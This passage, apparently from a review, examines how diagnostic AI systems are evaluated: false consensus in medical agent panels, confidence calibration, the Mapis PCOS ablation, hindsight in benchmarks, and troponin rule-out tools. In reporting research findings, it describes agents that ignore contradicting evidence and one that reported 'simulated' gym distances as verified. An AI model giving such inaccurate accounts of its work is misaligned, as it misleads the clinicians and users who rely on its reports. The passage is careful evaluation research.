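In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how agents that discuss a case as a panel, rather than work in a chain, reach their conclusions. They tested six medical multi-agent systems on 100 questions from each of six datasets, three with text and three with medical images. They ran each system with four language models for each type of question, which gave 14,400 cases.

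An auditing agent based on Gemini 3 Flash read the intermediate messages and looked for ten kinds of failure. The researchers had compiled the list from logs of earlier runs, and two clinical experts had tested it on 360 more. The table shows five of the ten.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| The final answer relies on an agent's title, such as "radiologist", instead of evidence | 28.8% |
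| An agent describes something that is not in the source material | 16.6% |
| The final answer combines arguments that contradict each other | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides an agent that was right | 5.1% |

In one pathology case, the first agent chose the right answer but mistook the specimen label in the image for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. A misread prolactin value could spread through a panel in the same way.

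The 98.4% is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that was right the first time should repeat itself. But it means agreement after a discussion is little better evidence than agreement before it. The 5.1% may make panels look safer than they are, because it counts only cases where at least one agent had the right answer. If a whole panel reads the same wrong laboratory value, there may be no correct minority to override.

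Reliance on titles rose from 35% the first time the panels combined their answers to 69% the third time. Discussion may be making the problem worse, but several of the systems continue to another round only if the agents still disagree, so the later rounds contain the harder cases, which could also explain the rise.

The auditor was also sometimes wrong. Zhu and colleagues asked physicians to review 200 failures it had flagged and 200 cases it had cleared. The physicians rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures it had missed. The questions were multiple-choice, and none of the systems had to rule out a mimic. Unsupported descriptions and reliance on titles were also more common with images, so both would probably be rarer with a PCOS record of text and numbers.

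### Evidence that nobody uses

A pipeline can also fail to use information it already contains that would correct an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The equivalent for the 27-year-old would be an exclusion agent that mentions her prednisone and still rules out NCCAH.

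An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the system changed its next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

Failures became visible a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with six after a wrong decision and five after a fabricated fact. This suggests that misreadings are harder to notice than fabrications, but the evidence is weak because there were only ten misreadings, and nearly all the fabrications came from a system whose much shorter runs limited how long any error could go unnoticed. A pipeline like Mapis has only a handful of steps, so an error could reach the final report in fewer than 8.5.

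Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures do not show how often agents catch errors. Runs in which an agent used the contradicting evidence may have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model did all the annotation, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with people. In the runs they could compare with existing human labels, though, it placed the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

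Sometimes the evidence is missing because the model made a diagnosis before requesting it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which a model misdiagnosed acute leukaemia as septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests.

When a model commits to a wrong diagnosis too early, it can often recognise the right one if given the missing evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models the evidence they had not waited for in such cases, and they then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49–78% of them, depending on the model. A model that confirms PCOS without a 17-hydroxyprogesterone result may therefore be able to interpret a high result correctly.

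### A wrong diagnosis without a mimic

A pass does not show that the patient meets the criteria for PCOS. He and colleagues describe a woman whom Mapis wrongly diagnosed with PCOS, although her testosterone and anti-Müllerian hormone were both normal. The system had counted mild acne and a hair-growth score of 1 as visible signs of excess androgens. (The score, called the modified Ferriman–Gallwey score, runs from 0 to 36.)

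He and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap", in which the system applies a rule mechanically where an expert would use judgement. The control logic supports part of that explanation. Mapis skips the blood tests once a patient has irregular cycles and visible signs, so its logic did not require it to weigh the normal testosterone against a doubtful sign.

However, the rule did not cause the error in the hair-growth score. The prompt that He and colleagues print sets the threshold at 2 and describes acne as weak evidence on its own. An agent that followed these instructions rigidly should have answered "No" or "Uncertain", and Mapis would then have checked the blood tests. The language model seems to have answered "Yes" by combining two weak signs, which is closer to bad judgement than to rigidity.

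This was an error in applying the criteria, and the exclusion step did not correct it because that step is designed to look for other diseases. But a doctor who reads that the system has excluded other causes may take this as support for the whole diagnosis, including the part that the exclusion agent never checked. Normal hormone levels would not have ruled out PCOS under the guideline, but they were a good reason to recheck such a low score.

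### How confident is the wrong answer?

A missed mimic does less damage if the system reports low confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a well-calibrated model gets about 30 of every 100 answers wrong when its confidence is 70%. Calibration therefore helps the user estimate how many errors to expect, but it does not prevent them.

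Expected calibration error is a common measure of how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group the model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 75 right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a set threshold. The confident error rate is the number of such errors divided by the total number of questions, including those the model got right.

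*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with a confidence threshold of 0.8. The study then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors | Abstained after removal | Confident errors after removal |
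|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

(The table omits Llama's results after removal because the published figures include more confident errors than errors.)

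On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and the other models were overconfident. Mistral was wrong half the time, but its confidence was almost always high. All five models are now old, and the two open ones are also small.

The researchers also warned the models that the clinical information might be incomplete. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers consider a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the questions were the same and accuracy barely changed either, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall. Removing the correct answer is a better test because it changes what the model should do.

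GPT-5 chose a wrong option on that test 81% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. But only 23% of its wrong answers were confident errors, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Hu and colleagues distinguish between a model being too confident in a wrong answer and a model answering despite low confidence because it is biased towards giving a response. GPT-5 often seems to have done the latter.

GPT-5's stated confidence gave a warning that its answers did not, and a pipeline loses that warning if its exclusion step passes on only the verdict. Sending every verdict with confidence below 80% for review would have caught most of GPT-5's wrong answers to the altered questions. It would probably also have held back many correct answers to the original questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%.

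A system can also be perfectly calibrated and still miss every case of a mimic. If it diagnoses PCOS with 96% confidence in all 1,000 candidates, and all but the 40 with NCCAH have PCOS, its confidence matches its accuracy. Its confident error rate is 4%, close to GPT-5's 3.4% on the exam questions, but all 40 errors are missed cases of NCCAH.

If the same system assigned its diagnoses 99.6% confidence, the level justified when every woman has had the test, it would be overconfident by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for GPT-4o on the exam questions. The missing test barely affects an average over all the patients, because 96% of them don't have the mimic. An evaluator would have to look separately at the 40 women who do have it to detect the failure.

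## Have exclusion steps been shown to catch mimics?

Measuring how often an exclusion step catches a mimic requires patients whose mimic has been confirmed by a reference standard, and a count of how many of them pass the step. He et al. do not report this count for Mapis. Their evidence is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a system and run the rest on the same patients.

### Mapis without its exclusion agent

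The test used August to October 2025 records from 170 patients at Shenzhen People's Hospital. Removing the exclusion step lowered precision, the share of PCOS diagnoses that were right, from 93.52% to 86.96%, and accuracy from 91.76% to 86.47%. Recall, the share of women with PCOS whom Mapis diagnosed, hardly changed (93.52% to 92.59%). He and colleagues conclude that the step is a necessary "safety valve".

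The paper gives percentages without the counts behind them, but a reader can work the counts out. It describes 100 women with PCOS and 70 controls. Those numbers can't have produced these results, because 93.52% of 100 women is not a whole number. A split of 108 and 62 reproduces every percentage for both versions of the system:

| | Full Mapis | Without the exclusion step |
|---|---|---|
| PCOS, diagnosed | 101 | 100 |
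| PCOS, not diagnosed | 7 | 8 |
| Control, wrongly diagnosed with PCOS | 7 | 15 |
| Control, correctly not diagnosed | 55 | 47 |

By this calculation, Mapis would have wrongly diagnosed 15 controls without the exclusion step, and it still wrongly diagnosed seven with it, so the evidence for the step comes from eight patients. For at least one of the seven, the woman with mild acne and a hair-growth score of 1, Mapis misapplied the PCOS criteria.

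Eight changes in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, since eight coin flips all land the same way only about once in 128 tries. But the step can only overturn a PCOS diagnosis, so removing it should never reduce the number of correct ones, yet that number fell from 101 to 100. Something else must have differed between the two runs. Commercial models can vary a little from run to run even at their least random setting, which He and colleagues used. Without results for each patient, nobody can tell how many of the eight changes came from the exclusion step.

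The controls are a bigger problem. He and colleagues chose eight women with abnormal uterine bleeding caused by ovulatory dysfunction, because it can look like PCOS. This is a bleeding pattern that many diseases can cause, including thyroid disease and high prolactin. The paper does not report how many of the women had either of these or NCCAH, so anywhere from none to all eight might have had a mimic on the exclusion agent's list.

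The scoring would not reveal the difference, because it covers only whether the system diagnosed PCOS. Suppose a control has a slightly raised TSH that has nothing to do with her bleeding. If the exclusion agent returns "Alternative: thyroid dysfunction", Mapis is scored as correct even though the named cause is wrong. The paper by He and colleagues does not report which causes the agent named or whether they were right.

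A system can also reduce false positives without looking for mimics. GPT-4.1 alone, with passages from the guideline in its prompt, reached a precision of 91.92%, which is consistent with eight false positives, only one more than the full Mapis. It achieved this partly by diagnosing PCOS less often, and it missed 17 of the 108 women who had the condition.

Another row of the ablation table may have precision and recall swapped. When He and colleagues merged the assessment agents into one, the table shows precision staying at 93.52% and recall falling to 84.87%, but no whole number of patients out of 108 gives 84.87%. Swapping the two figures fits exactly, with 101 of 108 PCOS cases diagnosed and 18 false positives. If they were swapped, merging the agents lowered precision more than removing the exclusion step did, so a fall in precision does not specifically indicate that mimics are getting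 through.

On the public dataset from Kerala, the figures are consistent with Mapis getting 98 of 109 test patients right and the best conventional model getting 97. He and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on this dataset.

The ablation suggests that the exclusion agent improves the final answers, but none of this evidence measures the agent's sensitivity for any mimic, which is the most important quantity. Because the hospital data contained only complete records, the ablation also cannot show what happens when a test is missing.

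### Listing a danger and ruling it out

AegisDx, the emergency care system with a screen for "must-not-miss" conditions, has been tested more broadly. Ma and colleagues compared it with a standalone language model on published case reports from three medical journals, and with GPT-5 on real notes from the emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System. The physicians who rated the answers for the real notes did not know which system had written them.

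| Cases | Measure | Comparison model | AegisDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* reports | Correct diagnosis in top three | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* reports | Correct diagnosis in top three | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* cases | Correct diagnosis in top three | 68.6% | 85.7% |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine* cases | At least one must-not-miss condition in top three | 52.0% | 78.0% |
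| 43 emergency department notes | Physicians' safety rating, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.55 |

AegisDx did better on every row. Its improvement on the real notes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but it is small, at 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The 78% is the result closest to exclusion, but it measures something different.

A must-not-miss condition is one that a doctor should consider, even if the patient turns out not to have it. Physicians agreed on a set of these conditions for each case, and AegisDx succeeded if its top three contained any of them. If the set included a heart attack, a torn aorta and a clot in the lung, naming the heart attack was enough, even for a patient with the clot. A program can also name a condition without judging whether it is present. For example, a program that listed NCCAH third for every woman with irregular periods and unwanted hair would capture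 it every time without reading any 17-hydroxyprogesterone results.

Such a list can still prompt a doctor to order the test, but it doesn't rule out any condition itself. The doctor has to do that from the test results, for every condition on every list.

*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of diagnoses made at hospital admission, gives an idea of how many false alarms come with watching for dangerous conditions. It measured how well models and a clinician identified six time-critical conditions, including heart attack, stroke and sepsis. The clinician caught 78% of them, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude caught 85%, GPT-5.5 75% and Nemotron-550B 70%, but only 25–28% of their warnings were right. In 200 randomly chosen visits, Claude warned of a critical diagnosis in 46, but the records showed one in only 14 of the visits. A model that the benchmark's developers had trained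 for the task was right in 78% of its warnings, but it caught only 54% of the conditions.

Prompting a model to be cautious seems to involve the same trade-off. In *Green Shielding* (2026), telling models to include safety-critical possibilities raised their coverage of dangerous diagnoses, but it always made their lists much longer and so less useful. The reference lists used to measure coverage can also be uncertain. When clinicians reviewed 50 questions, they found at least one dangerous diagnosis missing from the reference list in 28 of them, counting a diagnosis as missing if either of two reviewers wanted to add it. A capture rate of 78% therefore depends a good deal on who drew up the reference list.

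Accuracy on the final diagnosis is an even weaker guide. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the Mass General Brigham study, models that failed on most of the differential diagnoses still named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. A model can get the final diagnosis right despite a poor differential because the most likely disease is usually the correct one.

Some evaluations count dangerous errors directly. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tests agents on real emergency visits for chest pain and reports a dangerous-miss rate, based on clearly wrong answers in time-critical cases. A physician who graded 400 of the agents' diagnoses found a rate of 29.5%. The rate from an automated judge was 28.1% before its developers adjusted its scoring rules and 27.3% afterwards, even though its average score changed much more. Graders seem to agree more about the worst errors than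 about overall answer quality, which would help in counting missed mimics.

The miss rate also depends on the denominator. If 40 of 1,000 women have NCCAH and an exclusion step misses 20 of them, the missed cases are 2% of all the women and 50% of those with NCCAH. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how well the step detects NCCAH.

### How many mimics a test needs

The second figure is hard to measure for rare diseases because it takes many confirmed cases. If an exclusion step misses a share *m* of the women who have NCCAH, the chance that it catches all of *n* such women is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 women, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the step catches all 59, an evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 women the chance is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit for that conclusion.

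If 4% of candidates have NCCAH, finding 59 cases takes about 1,475 candidates. All of them need the reference-standard test, including the women the exclusion step cleared, because otherwise the missed cases would stay hidden.

Even this assumes a perfect score. An exclusion step that really misses only 2% of cases has a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a good system would fail the test more often than not. A realistic plan has to leave room for a miss or two:

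| Misses in the test | Confirmed cases needed | Candidates if 4% have the mimic | Candidates if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,475 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 93 | 2,325 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 124 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

A 5% limit on the miss rate is not very strict. To show a rate below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 confirmed cases with none missed. If 4% of candidates have the condition, finding that many cases would take about 7,500 candidates.

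These numbers apply to each mimic separately. Suppose a test set has 59 women with a mimic, of whom 57 have thyroid disease and two have NCCAH, and the exclusion step catches them all. The pooled result suggests a miss rate below 5%, but the NCCAH result is only two out of two, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%. Success at reading TSH values is weak evidence of success at reading 17-hydroxyprogesterone values, because the two tests have different units, thresholds and sources of error.

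Mapis had 62 controls. The study would have been just large enough if all 62 had been confirmed NCCAH cases and the agent had caught every one.

### Test sets with added mimics

Researchers can save money by collecting known cases. For example, they could take the records of 100 women with confirmed NCCAH from a specialist clinic, add the records of 100 women with PCOS, and measure sensitivity on 200 records instead of thousands. Researchers call this an enriched test set. Using one is probably the only affordable way to study the rarer mimics, but it changes several of the results.

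The predictive values are the easiest to correct. The earlier exclusion step, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, left a remaining risk of 0.44% in a clinic where 4% of candidates have NCCAH. In the enriched set, ten women with NCCAH pass the step along with 95 others, so the remaining risk is 9.5%. Alarms are more reliable in the enriched set, where 95% are right, than in the clinic, where only 43% are. An evaluator can correct both figures by taking the sensitivity and specificity from the enriched set and putting the clinic's own frequency into the formula.

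No formula corrects for how cases are selected for the test set. Women with confirmed nonclassic congenital adrenal hyperplasia (NCCAH) were diagnosed because a doctor noticed something, often clearly abnormal hormone levels. In an invented example, an exclusion step catches 98% of women with NCCAH whose 17-hydroxyprogesterone is clearly raised and 75% of those with a borderline level. If 90% of the NCCAH patients at a specialist clinic have clearly raised levels, the sensitivity measured there is 95.7%. If only half of all women with NCCAH do, the sensitivity across that whole group is 86.5%, and the step misses about three times as many women as the test suggested. The test set is most likely to lack the cases that previous doctors missed, which are the ones an exclusion step is supposed to catch.

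The choice of controls similarly affects specificity. Women with PCOS, some of whom were tested after ovulation or while taking biotin, are harder to tell from women with NCCAH than healthy women with regular periods are.

Known cases also have unusually good records. By the time a doctor confirms NCCAH, the patient has usually had a repeat sample, a stimulation test and perhaps genetic testing. If the evaluator leaves these results in, the exclusion step only has to read the diagnosis from the record. If the evaluator removes them, the record probably still contains a first 17-hydroxyprogesterone result, because that result brought most of these women to the clinic. Women whose doctors never ordered the test are missing from the known cases.

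General benchmarks also select for good records. Schwethelm and colleagues used their structured hospital data to build a test in which agents request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before naming one of 19 diseases. They chose 10,000 admissions with enough recorded evidence, so a heart attack case might have to include an electrocardiogram. The larger models diagnosed 82–88% of the cases correctly. An agent that requests a test missing from the record is told that the laboratory cannot perform it. This is sensible for an experiment on diagnosis, but it makes the task easier than working from a real record, where no message appears when a test is absent.

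An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by testing the exclusion step on two sets of patients. A set enriched with mimic cases gives the step's sensitivity for each mimic, ideally reported separately for clear and borderline cases. A set of consecutive patients, with any gaps in their records left in, shows how often the step raises a false alarm or lacks the data it needs.

### Cases written after the diagnosis

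Both kinds of test set usually come from old records, and whoever wrote the case summary often already knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao tried to measure how much this helps a model (*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, 2026). Their audit, HindAudit, used 27,489 emergency admissions from one US hospital.

For 1,053 of these patients, the researchers compared several descriptions of the same admission. One reconstructed what hospital staff knew when the patient arrived, using the triage record (main complaint, vital signs and urgency) and the patient's earlier medical history. Another was a benchmark-style summary that a language model wrote from the hospital's later notes, with a filter to check for the name of the diagnosis. A third was the history section of the discharge summary. Four small open models read each description and chose from 50 groups of diagnoses.

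| Description of the patient | Correct diagnosis, original patients | Correct diagnosis, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from arrival | 25.4% | 25.0% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.1% |

The held-out column shows a repeat on 1,091 other patients, with success criteria the researchers wrote down in advance. Deleting diagnosis names from every description didn't change the gap. The useful words included symptoms and synonyms that a list of disease names misses, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut.

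The 14-point gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra information in the summaries is ordinary history that a doctor could have collected without knowing the diagnosis. The reconstruction leaves out what a patient would have told a doctor on arrival, because the database has no emergency doctors' notes from the time. The models are well behind current ones, and a stronger model might benefit either more or less from the same hints.

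The benchmark-style summary affects comparisons between systems less than it affects their scores. Six agents that could order examinations scored 7.2 points higher on average with the summary, but their ranking barely changed. A hospital could still use such a benchmark to choose between two products, but not to decide whether either is safe.

For PCOS, mimics would be too easy to spot in case summaries written after the diagnosis was known. A summary written after a woman's NCCAH diagnosis may mention that her body hair appeared early in childhood and that her sister also has NCCAH, because the writer knew these facts were relevant. When she first saw a doctor about irregular periods, nobody may have asked about either, so an exclusion step that catches NCCAH from the summary could miss it from the original note.

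#### Results from a simulator

A further problem for benchmark developers is that an agent may order a test the patient never had, so the record contains no result for it. Many benchmarks have a second language model, called a gatekeeper, make up a plausible result. In their 2025 test of MAI-DxO, Nori and colleagues used a gatekeeper with access to the full case file, including the final diagnosis.

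A gatekeeper given the diagnosis could reveal it. Zhu, Li and Mao trained statistical models on real laboratory results to predict the diagnosis, then applied them to simulated results. Giving the simulators the diagnosis improved these predictions by at most 1.4 percentage points. The simulated results were less informative than real ones. Gatekeepers working from a prompt kept 16–62% of the diagnostic signal in the real results, depending on the gatekeeper and how the signal was measured. Simulators trained on hospital records kept 70–84%.

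Simulated tests may not be safe for evaluating an exclusion step, even if they make a benchmark harder. The researchers also found that gatekeepers turned unusual results into typical ones. When a real patient's result was normal but most patients with the disease have an abnormal one, a gatekeeper with the full history and diagnosis replaced it with the expected abnormal result 61% of the time. A gatekeeper with only the patient's main complaint did so 39% of the time.

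A woman with NCCAH is hard to diagnose if her 17-hydroxyprogesterone is 1.9 ng/mL, but a simulator of this kind would tend to give her a textbook value of 12. The exclusion step would then catch a mimic that it would have missed in the clinic. Some direct evidence supports this effect. In 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually diagnose from basic laboratory panels, the stronger of two agents had the correct diagnosis in its top five more often with simulated results than with real ones, by 8 percentage points. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the subset after the main test of agents was inconclusive.

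A gatekeeper that simulates test results also returns a result for every test, so none are ever missing. If an exclusion step's main weakness is treating missing results as normal, a benchmark with such a gatekeeper cannot detect it.

### A rule-out tool tested on thousands of patients

Heart attack research provides an example of stronger evidence. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, so a very low level in the blood makes a heart attack unlikely. Many other conditions, including kidney disease and heart failure, raise troponin too, so a high level doesn't confirm one. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoDE-ACS, a tool that combines the troponin level with age, sex, time since the symptoms began and other routine facts. It uses a large set of decision trees, not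 a language model, and returns a score from 0 to 100.

A score below 3 means a heart attack is unlikely, and a score of 61 or more means it is probable. Patients with scores in between have a second troponin test. The tool therefore has an output for insufficient evidence, which 29% of patients received after the first test.

Doudesis and colleagues trained CoDE-ACS on 10,038 patients in Scotland and tested it on 10,286 patients from seven other studies. Two clinicians independently reviewed all the information on each case, and a third settled disagreements. Of the test patients, 1,299 (13%) had had a heart attack. After one blood test, CoDE-ACS classed 6,265 patients as low-probability. Its sensitivity was 97.9%, so it missed about 27 heart attacks, or 0.4% of the low-probability group.

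The published confidence interval for that sensitivity, 97.6% to 98.2%, is too narrow. It matches a calculation based on all 10,286 patients, but only the 1,299 who had a heart attack count toward sensitivity. The correct interval is about 97.0% to 98.6%. This hardly affects the conclusion, because 1,299 cases are enough to show that the miss rate is very probably no higher than 3%.

The same mistake matters more in a later check on 1,571 US patients, 64 of whom had had a heart attack. Sensitivity was 98.4% (one missed case), with a published interval of 97.7% to 98.9%. With only 64 cases, the real sensitivity could be as low as about 92%. Heart attacks were about a third as common as in the main test and, as expected, the share of high-probability results that were correct fell from 75.5% to 61.5%. Sensitivity and specificity stayed much the same.

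CoDE-ACS is not clearly safer than existing practice. The standard approach measures troponin on arrival and again after an hour. In 5,634 patients with both measurements, CoDE-ACS ruled out heart attack in 57% on arrival, compared with 27% for the standard approach, but its negative predictive value was slightly lower (99.7% against 99.9%). For this reason, the review *Acute coronary syndromes* calls for thorough evaluation in independent datasets. Doudesis and colleagues also note that the tool works with one manufacturer's troponin test and that most of the patients were White. They add that troponin is part of the definition of a heart attack, so the tool and the reference standard partly rely on the same measurement.

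The tool had also not influenced anyone's care, because the seven studies had already finished enrolling patients. According to healthandcare.scot's *AI for early heart attack diagnosis*, clinical trials in Scotland have begun to assess the tool's effect on pressure in emergency departments.

Trials of related tools suggest that accurate exclusion may not be enough to improve patients' health. The RAPIDx AI trial tested one such tool in 12 Australian hospitals. Medicom reports that the trial included 3,029 patients and that the tool mainly had to distinguish the most common type of heart attack from other heart muscle injuries. This task is similar to an exclusion step because the other injuries also raise troponin. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024), the tool was safe and led to more appropriate treatment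 and further investigation, but it did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned readmissions within six months.

Troponin pathways that use no AI have had even larger trials. Radcliffe Cardiology's *hs-cTn Risk Stratification Safely Cuts ED Stays for ACS* reports that an early rule-out pathway was safe and shortened hospital stays in an analysis of 31,492 consecutive patients. In 2026, the PRESC1SE-MI trial compared the one-hour approach with a three-hour one across 67,624 visits to 20 hospitals. Within 30 days, 1.1% of patients on the faster pathway had died or had a new heart attack, compared with 1.2% on the slower one, Clinical Lab Products reports. The faster pathway did not shorten stays in this trial. The researchers suggested that specialist reviews and bed supply may matter more than testing speed, according to EMJ's *Rapid Heart Attack Testing and ED Stay*.

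The diseases themselves partly explain this difference in evidence. Heart attacks are common among people with chest pain. The CoDE-ACS test included 1,299 cases among 10,286 patients, but would have included only about 411 if 4% had been affected. Doctors also usually know within hours or days whether a patient had a heart attack, while a missed case of NCCAH may go undetected for years.

A study large enough to test an exclusion step for NCCAH is feasible. The radioimmunoassay group in Nakhleh and colleagues' Israeli study alone included 74 women with the disease, more than the 59 needed if the step catches every case. A developer could run the step on similar women's records, using only what was recorded before the stimulation test, and count how many cases it catches. This would still leave out women who were never referred because their doctors didn't suspect NCCAH.

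## Does agreement with clinicians show that an exclusion step is safe?

Giving every woman a stimulation test is expensive, so developers often compare a system with clinicians instead. If an exclusion step clears the same patients as experienced endocrinologists do, it seems about as safe as they are.

A good reason to use clinicians' judgement as the reference standard is that many diagnoses have no single test that settles them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) evaluated AMIE, a Google system, in a primary care clinic, and the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the chart eight weeks later. Tests had confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 of 98 cases, and in 35 it was the doctor's own presumption, without a test or specialist follow-up to support it.

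Clinicians also weigh context. A slightly high TSH in a woman with irregular periods cannot show whether her thyroid is disturbing her cycles, but an endocrinologist who knows her history can at least make an informed judgement.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US FDA accepts this kind of reference standard under certain conditions. The standard should be the best available method, which can be a set of clinical criteria, as it is for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Where no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one, independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects a sample.

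For NCCAH, though, there is a better method than clinical judgement. A clinician who decides from a record that a woman doesn't have NCCAH is predicting what a stimulation test and genetic analysis would show. Clinical judgement is therefore easier to defend for deciding whether a mimic explains a patient's symptoms than for deciding whether she has the condition.

### What 97% agreement can hide

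Suppose a clinician and an exclusion step each review the same 1,000 women:

| | System flags a mimic | System passes the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician flags a mimic | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Clinician finds no mimic | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system and the clinician agree on 970 of 1,000 women (97%), but the system identifies only 10 of the 30 mimic conditions the clinician found. A program that never flagged a mimic would also reach 97% agreement.

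Cohen's kappa is a common attempt to fix this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if each rater flagged patients at the same rate as before but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The clinician flags 3% of the women and the system flags 2%. By chance, both would flag 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.06% of them and both would clear 0.97 × 0.98 = 95.06%, so chance agreement is 95.12%. Kappa is then (0.97 − 0.9512) ÷ (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.39. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that passes everyone gets 0.

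Kappa is only 0.39 here despite the 97% agreement, which is a warning sign, but kappa is hard to interpret because it depends on how common the flags are. A better step that catches 90% of the clinician's mimics and passes 95% of the other women would have a kappa of 0.85 if the clinician flags half of all patients, but only 0.49 if the clinician flags 3%. Kappa also treats missed mimics and false alarms alike. Swapping the 20 missed mimics and 10 false alarms in the table leaves kappa at 0.39, but the system then catches half of the clinician's mimics instead of a third.

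Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high when one answer is very common, so it is poor at revealing missed rare mimics. In the table above, AC1 is 0.97, the same as for the program that passes everyone. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two automated judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes. The first misses all five unsafe notes, while the second catches all five but raises five false alarms. AC1 is slightly higher for the first judge (0.95 against 0.94), whereas kappa is 0 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

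Publishing the whole two-by-two table with two percentages is more informative. The FDA recommends calling these positive and negative percent agreement when the comparison is not with a reference standard. Here, the system flagged 10 of the 30 cases the clinician flagged (33%) and agreed with the clinician on 960 of the 970 cases the clinician did not flag (99%). Because the clinician flagged only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the first percentage runs from about 17% to 53%. That percentage also changes if the system's flags are the starting point, since the clinician flagged 10 of the system's 20 flagged cases (50%).

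### Mistakes that count as agreement

Even the full table cannot show whether the clinician was right. Suppose the clinician's 30 flags are all correct, but 40 of the 1,000 women have a mimic, so the clinician missed ten. If those ten are among the 960 women whom both cleared, the system's sensitivity is 10 of 40, or 25%. If they are the ten whom only the system flagged, its sensitivity is 50%, and ten correct flags appear in the table as false alarms.

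The first possibility is more likely when the clinician and the system use the same record. If nobody measured a woman's 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the record shows irregular periods, unwanted hair and no abnormal result, and both may treat NCCAH as ruled out. In the earlier example, 250 of 1,000 women had no test, and ten of those 250 had NCCAH. A clinician and a system that ruled it out for all 250 would agree perfectly on that group and miss all ten cases.

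Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how a reference standard can score a shared mistake as correct. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers scored the answers against a public dataset's labels and then against those of a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents.

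The panel found osteoarthritis in five knees that the public labels listed as healthy. The AI had also called two of these healthy, and students agreed with it 51 times. Those answers were correct under the public labels, but under the panel's labels the students had followed the AI in missing the disease. On the other three knees, the AI had found the disease, and students who agreed with it were wrong under the public labels.

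With the public labels, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. With the panel's labels, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Most of the difference between these results came from dropping 23 images that the panel could not classify, since the public labels gave a similar result on the remaining 27. The panel was itself an uncertain reference, because its members agreed little in their initial grades (kappa 0.18). The students had no medical training, so the effect may differ in size for doctors.

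### Patients who never get the reference test

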